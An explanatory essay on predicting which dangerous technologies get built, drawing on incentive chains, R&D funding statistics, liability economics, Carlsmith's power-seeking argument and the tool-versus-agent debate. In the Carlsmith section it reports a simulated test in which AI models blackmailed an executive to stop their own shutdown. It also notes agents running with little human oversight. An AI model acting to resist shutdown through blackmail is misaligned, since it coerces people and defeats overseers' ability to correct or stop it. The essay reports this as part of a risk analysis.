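# Predicting which dangerous technologies will be built from commercial and military incentives

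## What it means to predict dangerous technologies from incentives

Some analysts of catastrophic risk forecast which harmful technologies people will build by asking who would want them and who would pay. They consider what a company could earn from a product or what an army could do with a weapon, and they treat a technology as more likely to appear if it has eager backers. The method can draw on long-standing research in economics on how firms choose projects and in international security on why states acquire weapons.

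*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Many imaginable inventions could do that much damage, more than any government or research group can prepare for. Incentives offer one way to decide which to prepare for first.

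### Capability, intent and things nobody has built

Predicting dangerous technologies from incentives is part of a wider practice called threat modelling, which means setting out who could cause a harm, how and why, in order to decide what to guard against. Software engineers do this routinely. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* lists four questions for a team: what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did enough. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on the dangers of advanced AI, threat modelling means describing possible attackers and their motives, then working out what a given system would let them do.

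Defence analysts have a shorter rule, that a threat is capability times intent. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote that threat perception equals estimated capability times estimated intent. Because the two factors multiply, the threat is zero if either is zero, as with a well-armed neighbour that has no wish to attack or a hostile one that has no weapons. Singer was writing about disarmament, and he wanted states to remove the capability by handing their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell. Singer's formula describes how a threat looks to a worried government, which is guessing at both factors.

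The rule works badly for a technology that does not exist yet. Everyone's capability is zero today, so the threat comes out at zero, which does not help someone planning twenty years ahead. The analyst has to forecast the capability, and since a capability usually appears because someone decided to spend money on it, the analyst has to ask who would build it.

The relevant kind of intent also changes. Singer meant intent to do harm, but a developer only needs to want the technology. A company that wishes no one harm can still build something that kills many people, through an accident or a customer's misuse. An analyst therefore has to assess separately whether a technology will be built and whether it will cause harm.

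### The four terms

Written out, the reasoning is a chain of four terms:

Expected harm = (chance that the technology is feasible) × (chance that someone builds it, if feasible) × (chance of catastrophe, if built) × (size of the loss)

"Feasible" means that a developer with realistic resources could build the technology by a stated date. Incentive analysis estimates the second term and leaves the other three to engineers, biologists and others who know how the technology would work and fail.

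A close precedent is Carlsmith's argument about AI systems that might take power from humanity, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith separates whether such systems will become possible and affordable to build from whether anyone will have strong incentives to build them. He put the first at about 65 per cent by 2070, and his original overall estimate, after the remaining steps, was about 5 per cent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) keeps the split, with premises named Possibility and Incentives, but treats each premise as a free-standing claim, whereas Carlsmith makes each one conditional on those before it. Multiplying the probabilities requires the conditional form, because the chance that someone builds a thing, given that it can be built, differs from the chance that someone builds it at all.

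Suppose a hypothetical microbe that digests plastic waste has a 50 per cent chance of becoming feasible over the next twenty years, and that it could escape and destroy materials that hospitals and water systems depend on. Waste companies would pay well for it, so the chance that someone builds it, if feasible, is 80 per cent. If it is built, the chance of a catastrophic escape is 1 per cent, and an escape would kill ten million people. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 10,000,000, or 40,000 deaths. Now suppose that no waste company wants it, because burning plastic is cheaper, and that no army has a use for it. The chance that someone builds it might fall to 5 per cent, which would reduce the expected harm to 2,500 deaths even though the microbe would be just as dangerous.

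Because a probability cannot exceed one, an analyst who starts at 50 per cent for the second term can at most double the expected harm by discovering eager buyers, whereas discovering that there are no buyers can divide it by ten or by a hundred. Incentive analysis is therefore better at removing technologies from a list than at adding them, and the worst mistake an analyst can make with it is to overlook a builder. It also cannot make up for a bad estimate of another term. If nobody knows whether the chance of escape is one in ten thousand or one in ten, the expected harm in the first version of the example lies anywhere between 400 and 400,000 lives, a far wider gap than the difference in demand produced.

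Feasibility and demand are not independent, because customers who want a product pay for the research that makes it feasible. Each estimate also needs a date, and markets may be a poor guide to timing. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) forecast advances in 204 capabilities of electronic components, and adding indicators of product mix and manufacturer competition did not improve their forecasts of the next advance.

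### Motives, money and uses

An incentive here is what a developer expects to gain from building something, minus what it expects to pay. A developer can have an incentive to build something dangerous without wanting the danger. In Carlsmith's example, people pay well for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, so there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fireproof ones. The price of a safe alternative can therefore matter more to a forecast than whether anyone wants the dangerous feature.

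The developer's calculation also leaves out external harm, which is damage that falls on people other than the developer and its customers and that the developer does not pay for. If the waste company in the example would bear none of the cost of an escape, raising the chance of escape from 1 to 10 per cent does not change its reasons for building, so demand and danger can rise together. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) cites David Forrest on the opposite extreme. Forrest argued that if the law made developers of nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) strictly liable for all damage, none could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody would begin. He was explaining why liability could not replace regulation.

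Developers expect to gain mostly in two ways. A commercial motive is the expectation of profit from selling a product or service. A defence motive is the expectation of military or intelligence advantage over a rival, or of protection from one. Armed forces care about military utility, which is how well a weapon does a job they need done, including whether they can aim, control and rely on it. So destructive power alone does not create a defence motive. Either motive can lead to a race, in which each developer gains by finishing first and may cut back on safety to do so.

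The body that pays for work, which economists call the funder, is often different from the body that does it, the performer. For example, as a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, Joy wrote parts of a version of the Unix operating system, and then took a job working for DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, to put that software on the internet. Whether this looked like a university project or a military one depended on whether an observer considered the performer or the funder. The distinction is awkward for basic research, which is done to gain knowledge without a particular product in view, because the performer may have no buyer in mind and the funder may have only a vague one.

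Biologists tend to call a technology dual-use if it has both peaceful and harmful uses, and defence analysts if it has both civilian and military ones. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, use the second sense and compare dual-use technologies with a narrower class, general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. According to economists, general-purpose technologies have great scope for continual improvement, spread into many uses across many industries, and bring their full benefits only when other technologies change around them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

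Ding and Dafoe note that every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose. Aircraft engines, for example, serve airlines and air forces but have few other uses. The distinction matters for a forecast because general-purpose technologies depend less on any single backer. If one defence ministry is the only likely buyer of a weapon, it can bring the second term close to zero by changing its mind, whereas no single buyer has that much influence over electricity. Armed forces may support a general-purpose technology in its early years, as the US Army Signal Corps did with the transistor, but they typically rely on the civilian economy to advance it after that.

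### Where the reasoning comes from

Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published his essay in *Wired* in April 2000. He was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, partly because of who was building them. Government laboratories had developed the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, largely for military ends, while companies were doing almost all the work on the new technologies, for profit. Joy also thought that small groups could misuse these technologies without rare materials or large facilities.

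Joy called for relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. It is one form of technological restraint, a decision to delay, abandon or never start a technology that someone had reason to want. Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. In his account, officials saw that the weapons would take enormous effort to create and that rogue states or terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country would be safer without them. This argument rested on incentives as much as conscience, and it persuaded a government that was both the developer and the customer. Joy conceded that relinquishment would be harder for companies, because their technologies do not divide neatly into commercial and military uses and inspectors would have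 to examine firms that depend on trade secrets. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) rejected the proposal within months in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer.

Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent its development. In the chain, this sets the second term close to one wherever the profits look large. He held that this applies at least to a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. But his supporting argument shows only that a ban is very unlikely to be completely effective, and an imperfect ban may still delay a technology for decades. Bostrom allowed that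 imperfect regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but for a nanobot that copies itself in the wild, he thought a single breach could be fatal.

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks this too dismissive of bans. A ban, like a house lock, can be useful even if it won't stop everyone who is determined. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) suggests that public opposition plausibly stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, despite their commercial potential. A defender of Bostrom could reply that these technologies then had no large commercial potential after all. Nielsen anticipates this reply and answers that commercial potential is not a fixed property of a technology, since public feeling can change it. Anyone checking Bostrom's claim against history therefore has to estimate a technology's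 profits before looking at the outcome, and without subtracting the cost of public opposition, because otherwise the claim becomes true by definition.

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews many attempted bans and finds that demand is one of several influences on whether they succeed. Bans tend to fail when people strongly want the technology, when they can develop it in small, cheap facilities, and when many parties have a say. They can work when the equipment is large and visible, when few people want the result, or when one authority decides and enforces. None of the bans reviewed was completely effective, which fits Bostrom's argument about enforcement better than his broader claim about prevention.

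Even if a dangerous technology probably can't be prevented, it may be possible to influence when it arrives. Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. In biology, that would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors first, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. Sorting technologies into these two groups is difficult. A missile shield is meant to protect, but Nielsen notes that a country with one has less to fear from retaliation and may be readier to strike first. Bostrom's own list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence, because he thought it would help to manage nanotechnology and other threats. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it now.

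Bostrom (2009) later took the thought about inevitability much further. In *The Future of Humanity*, he set out the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease. Because of that condition, a lasting collapse of research would not disprove the conjecture. Bostrom wrote that it could be false if some capability is physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people try, or if people never develop the one technology that would provide it. He added that people who have a capability will not necessarily use it.

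If the conjecture were true, the second term of the chain would approach one for any important capability, given enough time, and incentives would determine only when and in what order the capabilities arrived. But the conjecture sets no deadline, so a long period in which nobody builds something cannot refute it. That makes it little help to a forecaster, as one of Sandberg's examples shows. Charles Babbage conceived his mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg remarks that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts. A forecaster who predicted in 1830 that nobody would build the machine within a hundred years would have been right.

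## Who pays for research and who carries it out

An analyst who forecasts technologies from incentives has to decide whose incentives to study. Joy thought that companies were doing almost all the work on the technologies that worried him, and many people hold the broader view that most fundamental work happens in commercial research. If they are right, a forecaster can find most future technologies by asking what would sell, but otherwise this method will miss whatever starts in a university or a government laboratory before anyone has thought of a customer.

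Who pays for "fundamental" research and who carries it out depends largely on whether the term means research into how the world works or whatever work does most to extend what people can build. Governments publish yearly figures on the first, but nobody has an equally good measure of the second. In AI, a count of the leading systems is a rough substitute.

### How the statistics divide research

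Official statistics divide research and development (R&D) into basic research, applied research and experimental development. Basic research has no particular application in view, while applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products and processes or improve old ones. These definitions come from the Frascati Manual, a handbook that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published since the 1960s. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US government office that tracks research spending, repeats them in *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026).

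In the earlier example of the plastic-digesting microbe, a biologist who studies, with no use in mind, how enzymes break chemical bonds is doing basic research. A colleague who searches for an enzyme to break down one common plastic is doing applied research. A waste company that breeds the microbe to survive in its tanks is doing experimental development, and will probably spend more than both biologists combined.

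Statisticians record each dollar of research spending under both its funder and its performer. A federal grant to a university chemist counts as federal funding and as university performance. The two shares differ most for the federal government, which paid for 19 per cent of American R&D in 2024 and carried out 8 per cent, according to the National Science Board in *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Of the money businesses spent on R&D, 99 per cent went to work inside the business sector.

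### Basic research in the United States

American R&D spending was $937 billion in 2023, and NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) gives an estimate of $993 billion for 2024. Businesses funded 75 per cent of the 2024 total and performed 77 per cent. These totals alone don't confirm the premise, because two-thirds of the money went on experimental development and the business share differs greatly between categories of R&D.

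| Type of R&D, 2024 estimates | Spending | Share that businesses performed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $145 billion | 32% |
| Applied research | $180 billion | about 63% |
| Experimental development | $668 billion | 91% |
| All R&D | $993 billion | 77% |

(The National Science Board printed 6 per cent for applied research, which must be a misprint, because its other figures imply about 63.)

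Universities performed 48 per cent of basic research in the United States, more than any other sector. The federal government was the largest funder, with $58.8 billion, or 40.6 per cent of the total (Cobb 2026, *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals*). Businesses funded 34 per cent. So companies neither fund nor perform most fundamental research in the United States, if "fundamental" means basic. They devote about 6 per cent of their own R&D to basic research, compared with 63 per cent at universities.

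The premise is closer to the truth than it used to be, because businesses now fund more US R&D than the federal government does. Federal R&D funding peaked in 1964 at 1.86 per cent of GDP, when business funding was below 1 per cent. By 2024 federal funding had fallen to 0.63 per cent and business funding had risen to 2.54 per cent, four times as much. Funding for basic research has also shifted towards business. In 2000 the federal government funded 58 per cent of it and businesses 19 per cent. On the Board's figures, federal funding of basic research grew by about 40 per cent after inflation between 2000 and 2024, but business funding more than tripled.

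If the federal and business shares of basic research funding kept changing at their current rates, businesses would become the largest funder before 2030. The White House's proposed budget for fiscal 2026 would cut federal spending on basic research to $29.5 billion, from $44.7 billion the year before, and a cut of that size would bring the date forward. The business share is less certain than the federal one, because NCSES asks performers how much of their federal money goes to each type of research but has to use a model to estimate the split for money from other sources. Even if businesses matched federal funding, others would still do most of the laboratory work.

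These categories correspond loosely to the terms of the chain in the previous section. Basic research mostly affects whether a technology becomes feasible, and experimental development is where someone builds it. Commercial incentives are therefore better evidence of whether someone will build a technology than of whether it will become feasible.

### What defence budgets buy

Defence received 53 per cent of the federal budget for R&D and research facilities in fiscal 2024, or $105.7 billion out of $199.3 billion, according to NCSES's *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026). The defence R&D budget without buildings and major equipment was $95.9 billion, and $2.8 billion of that, about 3 per cent, went to basic research. Half of the health R&D budget went to basic research.

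The Pentagon's budget for research, development, test and evaluation was $148 billion in fiscal 2024. Basic research received $2.6 billion and applied research $7.6 billion. Three stages of development, from early technology through prototypes to complete systems, received $77 billion. Another $51 billion went to upgrading systems already in service or approved for full production, work the government no longer counts as R&D. DARPA, which has a reputation for speculative projects, had $4.4 billion, about half as much as the Missile Defense Agency.

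A budget like this is useful for short-term forecasts, because a prototype shows that an armed force has already chosen what it wants. It is much less useful for guessing what will be possible in twenty years. Most of the money also goes to companies or other outside bodies, and the Defense Department supplies 80 per cent of all federal R&D money that goes to businesses. Classifying research only by who carries it out would therefore count a good deal of weapons research as commercial.

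The small defence budget for basic research may matter more than its size suggests. Between 2002 and 2023, researchers acknowledged Defense Department funding in about 198,000 scientific articles, a tenth as many as acknowledged the Department of Health and Human Services. But the defence-funded articles reached the most-cited 1 per cent at about 3.6 times the world average rate, the highest rate among the nine large agencies the National Science Board compared. Citations measure attention from other scientists, so this is evidence that the department picks influential work, but not evidence of whether that work led to weapons.

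### China, Japan and Germany

Business also leads in total R&D outside the United States. The OECD (2026) found that business accounted for 73 per cent of R&D spending across its member countries in 2024, up from 67 per cent in 2010.

After adjusting for what money buys in each country, the OECD put Chinese R&D spending in 2024 at 102 per cent of the American level. At market exchange rates it was about 50 per cent. The adjustment relies on price comparisons designed for whole economies, and laboratory equipment and researchers' salaries may not follow the general price level. Neither total separates basic research from development, so one can't infer that China now does as much basic research as the United States.

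What companies study also depends heavily on what their country's industries already sell. Carmakers and their suppliers accounted for 34 per cent of business R&D in Germany in 2021 and 28 per cent in Japan in 2022. In the United States in 2022, information and communication services had the largest share, 30 per cent, and pharmaceuticals had 17 per cent. China spent $117 billion on business R&D in computers, electronics and optical products, more than any other country.

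Governments are moving research money towards defence. Across the OECD countries, government R&D budgets fell by 4.1 per cent after inflation in 2024, but defence R&D budgets rose by 1.2 per cent. The defence increase was 11.5 per cent in the European Union and 17.9 per cent in Japan. Budgets for energy and environmental research fell by 8 per cent. The OECD did not break the defence increase down by type of research, but if defence research elsewhere resembles the Pentagon's, governments are funding more development at the expense of earlier-stage research.

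### Frontier AI

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any time, fits the premise far better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 on their own and five with universities. Universities produced one on their own, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Cost is a likely reason, since the models that took the most computing power to train have come from industry.

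The count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that selects models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are often cited. The count doesn't include every model, and a university team that discovers a better training method may never appear in it, because a company will use the method in a larger model.

Universities, by contrast, produced 68 per cent of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11 per cent. Stanford HAI found that six of the hundred most-cited papers from that year came from industry, down from 19 for 2022. However, companies have become more secretive. Developers, including companies, released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and the leading companies also withhold the size of their models and data. Unpublished company research probably explains part of the fall in industry's most-cited papers. Counting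 notable models exaggerates industry's role in discovery and counting papers understates it, and there is no agreed way to combine the two measures.

Two surveys looked for projects that aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45. Its follow-up, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), identified 72, which were in 37 countries according to The Millennium Project, a group that studies the future. Both totals are lower bounds, and the second survey found many projects that the first had missed, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

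The surveys also show that motives are hard to establish from the outside. Most corporate projects did not state profit as a goal, though Fitzgerald and colleagues remark that many presumably sought it. A forecaster who relied on mission statements in 2020 would have concluded that few companies were pursuing AGI for money. Military involvement is even harder to detect. Some projects had government or military backing, but the researchers worked from public information, so they would have missed a secret programme. According to the Millennium Project, the amount of classified government funding for AGI is unknown.

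### Spending and discovery

Secrecy and loose accounting make all these numbers less reliable. In the official US survey for 2023, some companies stopped reporting expenses that did not meet the definition of R&D. This made the national total noticeably lower than it would have been under the old reporting habits, and NCSES does not plan to correct the earlier years. The earlier totals therefore include some company spending that was not R&D, which makes growth since 2022 look slower than it was.

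The boundary of basic research is also unclear. Organizations that carry out research reported $58.8 billion of federally funded basic research in 2024, but the federal budget for that fiscal year included only $44.9 billion for it. The two sources cover slightly different periods and count money at different stages, but the gap of about $14 billion still suggests that a university may call a project basic when the agency paying for it has an application in mind.

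Spending is a poor measure of discovery because a prototype can cost a thousand times more than the idea behind it. A field might therefore make its most important advances on a small part of its budget. Patent citations offer another measure. US patents issued in 2024 contained about 642,000 citations to scientific articles. Articles from American universities received 29 per cent of these citations and articles from American companies 7 per cent, with most of the rest going to foreign articles. Businesses own 85 per cent of the patents awarded to American owners, so companies that patent an invention seem to draw on academic science much more than on each other's published work. A citation does not prove that the inventor needed the article, and companies publish less of what they know than universities do. Even so, a ratio of four to one would be surprising if companies did most fundamental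 research.

The premise holds for building frontier AI systems, and probably for much of software too, which accounts for 42 per cent of American business R&D. Computer chips are a similar case. American companies spent $39 billion on nanotechnology in 2023, and chipmakers did 70 per cent of that work. Most of this spending does little to support Joy's fears about who was developing nanotechnology, because making smaller circuits is very different from building the self-copying machines he had in mind.

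Companies do much of the development of weapons, but their customer is usually a government, so their involvement does not make the motive commercial. Commercial incentives are probably not the main driver of research in mathematics, the physical sciences and the earth sciences. More than half of federal research money in each of those fields goes to basic research, while business R&D is concentrated in a few industries such as software, drugs and electronics.

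Biology is the field where it is hardest to tell whether companies or government will direct research, because companies spend so much on it. American businesses spent $136 billion on biotechnology R&D in 2023. If 6 per cent of that went to basic research, as it does for businesses in general, the total would be about $8 billion, compared with $22.7 billion for basic research in the federal health budget for 2024. Businesses would have to spend about 17 per cent of their biotechnology R&D money on basic research to match the government. Drug companies may well devote a larger share to basic research than the average firm, but nearly three times the average is a lot to assume. It is safer to expect that companies will decide which biological discoveries become products, while public agencies will continue to choose much of what biologists study, including in research on dangerous pathogens.

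## How commercial motives decide what gets built

A company decides whether to turn a discovery into a product by comparing expected revenue with expected costs. Danger to other people counts only to the extent that the company expects to pay for it, so a project can be profitable while leaving everyone else much worse off.

### A firm's decision

A firm deciding what to build first considers how much revenue it can keep. This is usually less than the technology is worth to the world, because customers get some of the benefit and competitors copy what they can. This problem is serious for AI companies. According to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, a company that releases the best model on the market will probably face a better one within a few months, along with a free one that performs about as well as its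 own.

From that revenue the firm subtracts the cost of development and its expected liability, which is the chance that it will have to pay for damage multiplied by the amount it would pay:

Expected gain = revenue it can keep − development cost − expected liability

Harm to outsiders enters a firm's profit calculation only when the victims can work out who harmed them, prove it in court and collect damages.

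Suppose a project would cost a firm $60 million and bring in $100 million in revenue. There is a 0.5 per cent chance that the product causes $20 billion of damage to others, so the expected harm is $100 million. But the firm has only $200 million in assets, and a court cannot collect more than that. Its expected liability is therefore 0.5 per cent of $200 million, or $1 million, and the firm expects to gain $39 million. If revenue is a fair measure of what customers get from the product, the expected cost to society is $160 million for a benefit of $100 million.

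Lawyers call a firm or person judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full amount they owe for harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models mathematically how this changes behaviour. In one example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million could build a nuclear power plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

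Both effects appear in the example if the firm can buy a safeguard that costs 10 and cuts the chance of an accident from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. The table compares the firm with a much richer one when both are under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for any damage it causes, however careful it was.

| | Assets 200, no safeguard | Assets 200, safeguard | Assets 20,000, no safeguard | Assets 20,000, safeguard |
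|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Expected liability | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| Firm's expected gain | 39 | 29.8 | −60 | 10 |
| Expected harm to others | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |

The small firm earns more without the safeguard, while the large firm is profitable only with it. A firm needs assets of at least 2,500 before this safeguard pays for itself. Under a negligence rule, which excuses a firm that took proper care, 2,000 is enough, because the safeguard then removes the whole liability instead of four-fifths of it. But Shavell points out that a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so even a rich firm may take on too many dangerous projects. Forecasters should also expect small companies, or subsidiaries with few assets, to take up some projects that large companies have turned down.

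A company's size matters less when the damage is catastrophic. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, around nine times the value of a $1.75 trillion company. Every company is judgment-proof against a disaster on that scale because none could pay for it.

Insurance does not solve the problem by itself. Full cover for the small firm would cost 100 at a fair price, and 99 of that would pay for losses the firm would never have had to bear. Shavell shows that a firm in this position buys no cover unless it dislikes risk and has assets above some critical level. If it buys cover, it may become less careful, because the insurer now pays for accidents. Insurers can prevent this by charging careless firms more, but only if they can tell which firms are careless. They can check whether a utility has installed a safety device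 much more easily than they can check how well it trains its operators. Shavell (2005) later studied rules that require a minimum of assets or insurance.

### Markets, early products and lawful customers

Much of the cost of development is fixed. Designing a drug or training an AI model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Revenue grows with the number of buyers, but a company cannot lose more than its assets, however many people it puts at risk. Companies are therefore likely to prefer technologies with large markets, even when a larger market could mean a larger disaster.

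Companies also need something to sell before the technology is finished. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, 100 received in ten years is worth about 39 today, and the project in the example no longer covers its cost. Selling an early version shortens the wait. A company working towards the plastic-digesting microbe described earlier might first sell an enzyme to recycling plants. AI companies sold chatbots and coding assistants while they worked on more capable systems, and the sales gave investors evidence of demand. A company whose technology is useless until it is finished needs much more patient backers.

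Companies have a reason to distribute products widely, especially software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Each new customer adds revenue for the company and a small chance of misuse, which would mostly harm other people. Some AI companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, which lets anyone run the model and remove its safeguards. According to an analysis cited by CNAS, these open-weight models have about 30 per cent of the market and cost roughly a tenth as much as closed ones.

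Companies also avoid products with no lawful customers. A firm that sold pandemic viruses to the public would have few legal buyers, and its managers could go to prison, a penalty that is just as severe when the firm has few assets. But the ingredients of a dangerous product can be legal to sell. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, gives the example of horsepox, a close relative of smallpox. Researchers made it from DNA fragments they had ordered, in roughly six months and for about $100,000. An analyst who considered only whether anyone could sell a poxvirus would have missed the trade in DNA.

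A firm may also build a technology for its own use. CNAS points out that a company whose AI could pick winning stocks might earn more by trading on the picks than by selling them, and that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek began as a side project of a trading firm. A biotech company could likewise use a powerful model to automate its own research and never offer the model to anyone else. So the absence of a product on the market is weak evidence that nobody is building the technology.

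Protective technologies often do badly on these tests. Leigh argues that a firm captures the gains from greater capability, while much of the gain from better defences goes to rivals and future generations, so we are better at inventing "the rifle than the gun safe". Gun safes are an imperfect example, because they protect the owner's family and so people do buy them. The shortage of protective technologies should be worst where they protect everyone, whether or not they pay, as with surveillance for new pathogens.

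Executives do not always make these calculations, or make them well. In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company had no plans to make revenue and would one day ask its AI how to earn a return for investors. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, apparently sold better than their makers expected, while OpenAI's video app Sora went viral and then earned less than it cost to run. As of spring 2026, documents prepared for investors projected profits from 2028 at Anthropic and from 2030 at OpenAI. Forecasters therefore have to estimate what investors will believe a technology can earn, and how long they will believe it, more than what it will actually earn.

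### Carlsmith's incentive premise

The second premise of Carlsmith's argument is the most detailed use of this kind of reasoning about AI. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or business strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a picture of the world accurate enough to predict how gaining or losing power would affect those objectives. Carlsmith gave an 80 per cent chance that there would be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems by 2070, if they were feasible and affordable.

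Carlsmith gives most weight to usefulness. Running a company, designing an experiment or winning a war involves choosing actions for their likely results, with little room for trial and error. A system that cannot do this can only assist with such work. He adds that a general planner might be the cheapest system to build, even for jobs that do not need one. Many valuable tasks come with little training data, so a developer might train one system that learns new tasks quickly instead of hundreds of narrow ones. He also thinks that planning could arise unintentionally. Training a model hard enough to predict text may produce one that plans internally, and the developer may be unable to tell. All three reasons count as incentives in the broad sense of his flammable-table example.

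The remaining 20 per cent covers the possibility that planning and awareness of power are not very useful. Translating a document or classifying a protein does not seem to need them, and Carlsmith thinks that people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a task requires. Companies might also divide the work among several systems. To replace a chief executive's strategic planning, one system could propose plans, a second could predict their effect on earnings, a third could predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth could break the chosen plan into tasks. Together the systems would pursue the company's long-term profits even though no single one did, so dividing the work does not necessarily avoid the kind of system that worries him. It does leave places where a human can check the work, at least until competitors find that it is faster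 to remove the human.

In late 2026 the premise looks more than 80 per cent likely. Companies sell systems that plan and carry out long tasks, and customers pay a good deal for them. There is also evidence that such systems have the awareness of power Carlsmith had in mind, although nobody advertises it. Leigh's lecture describes a simulation in which Anthropic had a model manage a company's email. The model found out that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Given the same scenario, most other leading models blackmailed him most of the time. The scenario was artificial, but to behave this way a model had to represent what the shutdown meant for its task and what would stop the executive. That ability seems to have come with the general competence customers wanted, without any of them asking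 for it, which supports Carlsmith's point about unrequested planning.

Companies have a weaker incentive to deploy a dangerous technology than to build it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown security flaws in software, and the company gave access only to approved users working on cyber defence. Carlsmith's premise combines building and deploying, but a forecaster may want to separate them.

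Being nearly certain of this premise changes his conclusion little. His six original probabilities multiply to 5.1 per cent, and replacing the 80 per cent with 100 gives 6.4. (He had already raised his overall estimate above 10 per cent in 2022.) Critics have also attacked this premise the least. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* lists objections to the claims that such systems are possible, that they would disempower humanity and that this would be a catastrophe, then disputes at length the case for expecting them to seek that much power. It does not object to the claim that people will want to build them.

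### Tools, services and agents

Writers on AI disagreed about this premise years before anyone could check it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a range of services, each with a bounded job, rather than as a single agent with lasting goals of its own. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only give advice would lose out to systems that act. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* quotes a later version of his argument, that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". In one of his examples, people would rather be driven to their destination than given good directions. He expected regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the move to agents, but not to remove the pressure for it.

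Gwern was right about what customers would pay for. CNAS reports that AI agents went from a niche product to a possible threat to the whole business-software industry in the months it took to write its study. These agents can use other software, browse the web and spend money on a user's behalf. AEI's *Augment or Automate* cites internal Anthropic data showing that more than three-quarters of the use of its Claude models was automation, in which businesses handed over complete tasks with very little human oversight. That figure probably includes many short tasks that involve little or no planning, but it still shows buyers choosing finished work over advice. Even critics who want the companies to stop agree that the motive is commercial. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, the laboratories are making AI more agentic because it makes business sense and their users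 want it.

Drexler was closer to the truth about the form of the product. A customer usually hires an agent for a particular job, with access to particular accounts, and the agent stops when the job is done. Companies sell this service by subscription. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler saying that he took the importance of agents for granted and did not mean to disregard concerns about them. Much of his case, as Carlsmith reads it, was about whether anyone needs agents that improve themselves or pursue goals without limit, and the success of an agent that books flights does not settle that. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled the economics of AI that only assists people and of agents that can copy themselves and do tasks at least as well as humans. The products of 2026 lie somewhere between these extremes.

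The two forecasts were therefore less opposed than they seemed. Carlsmith's definition of planning allows for a system that has objectives only while working on a task, so a system can be both a bounded service and an agent. The remaining dispute is whether the bounds will last. Customers who pay for finished work have a reason to give an agent longer jobs and access to more accounts, and to have it stop for approval less often. The automation figures suggest that many are doing so.

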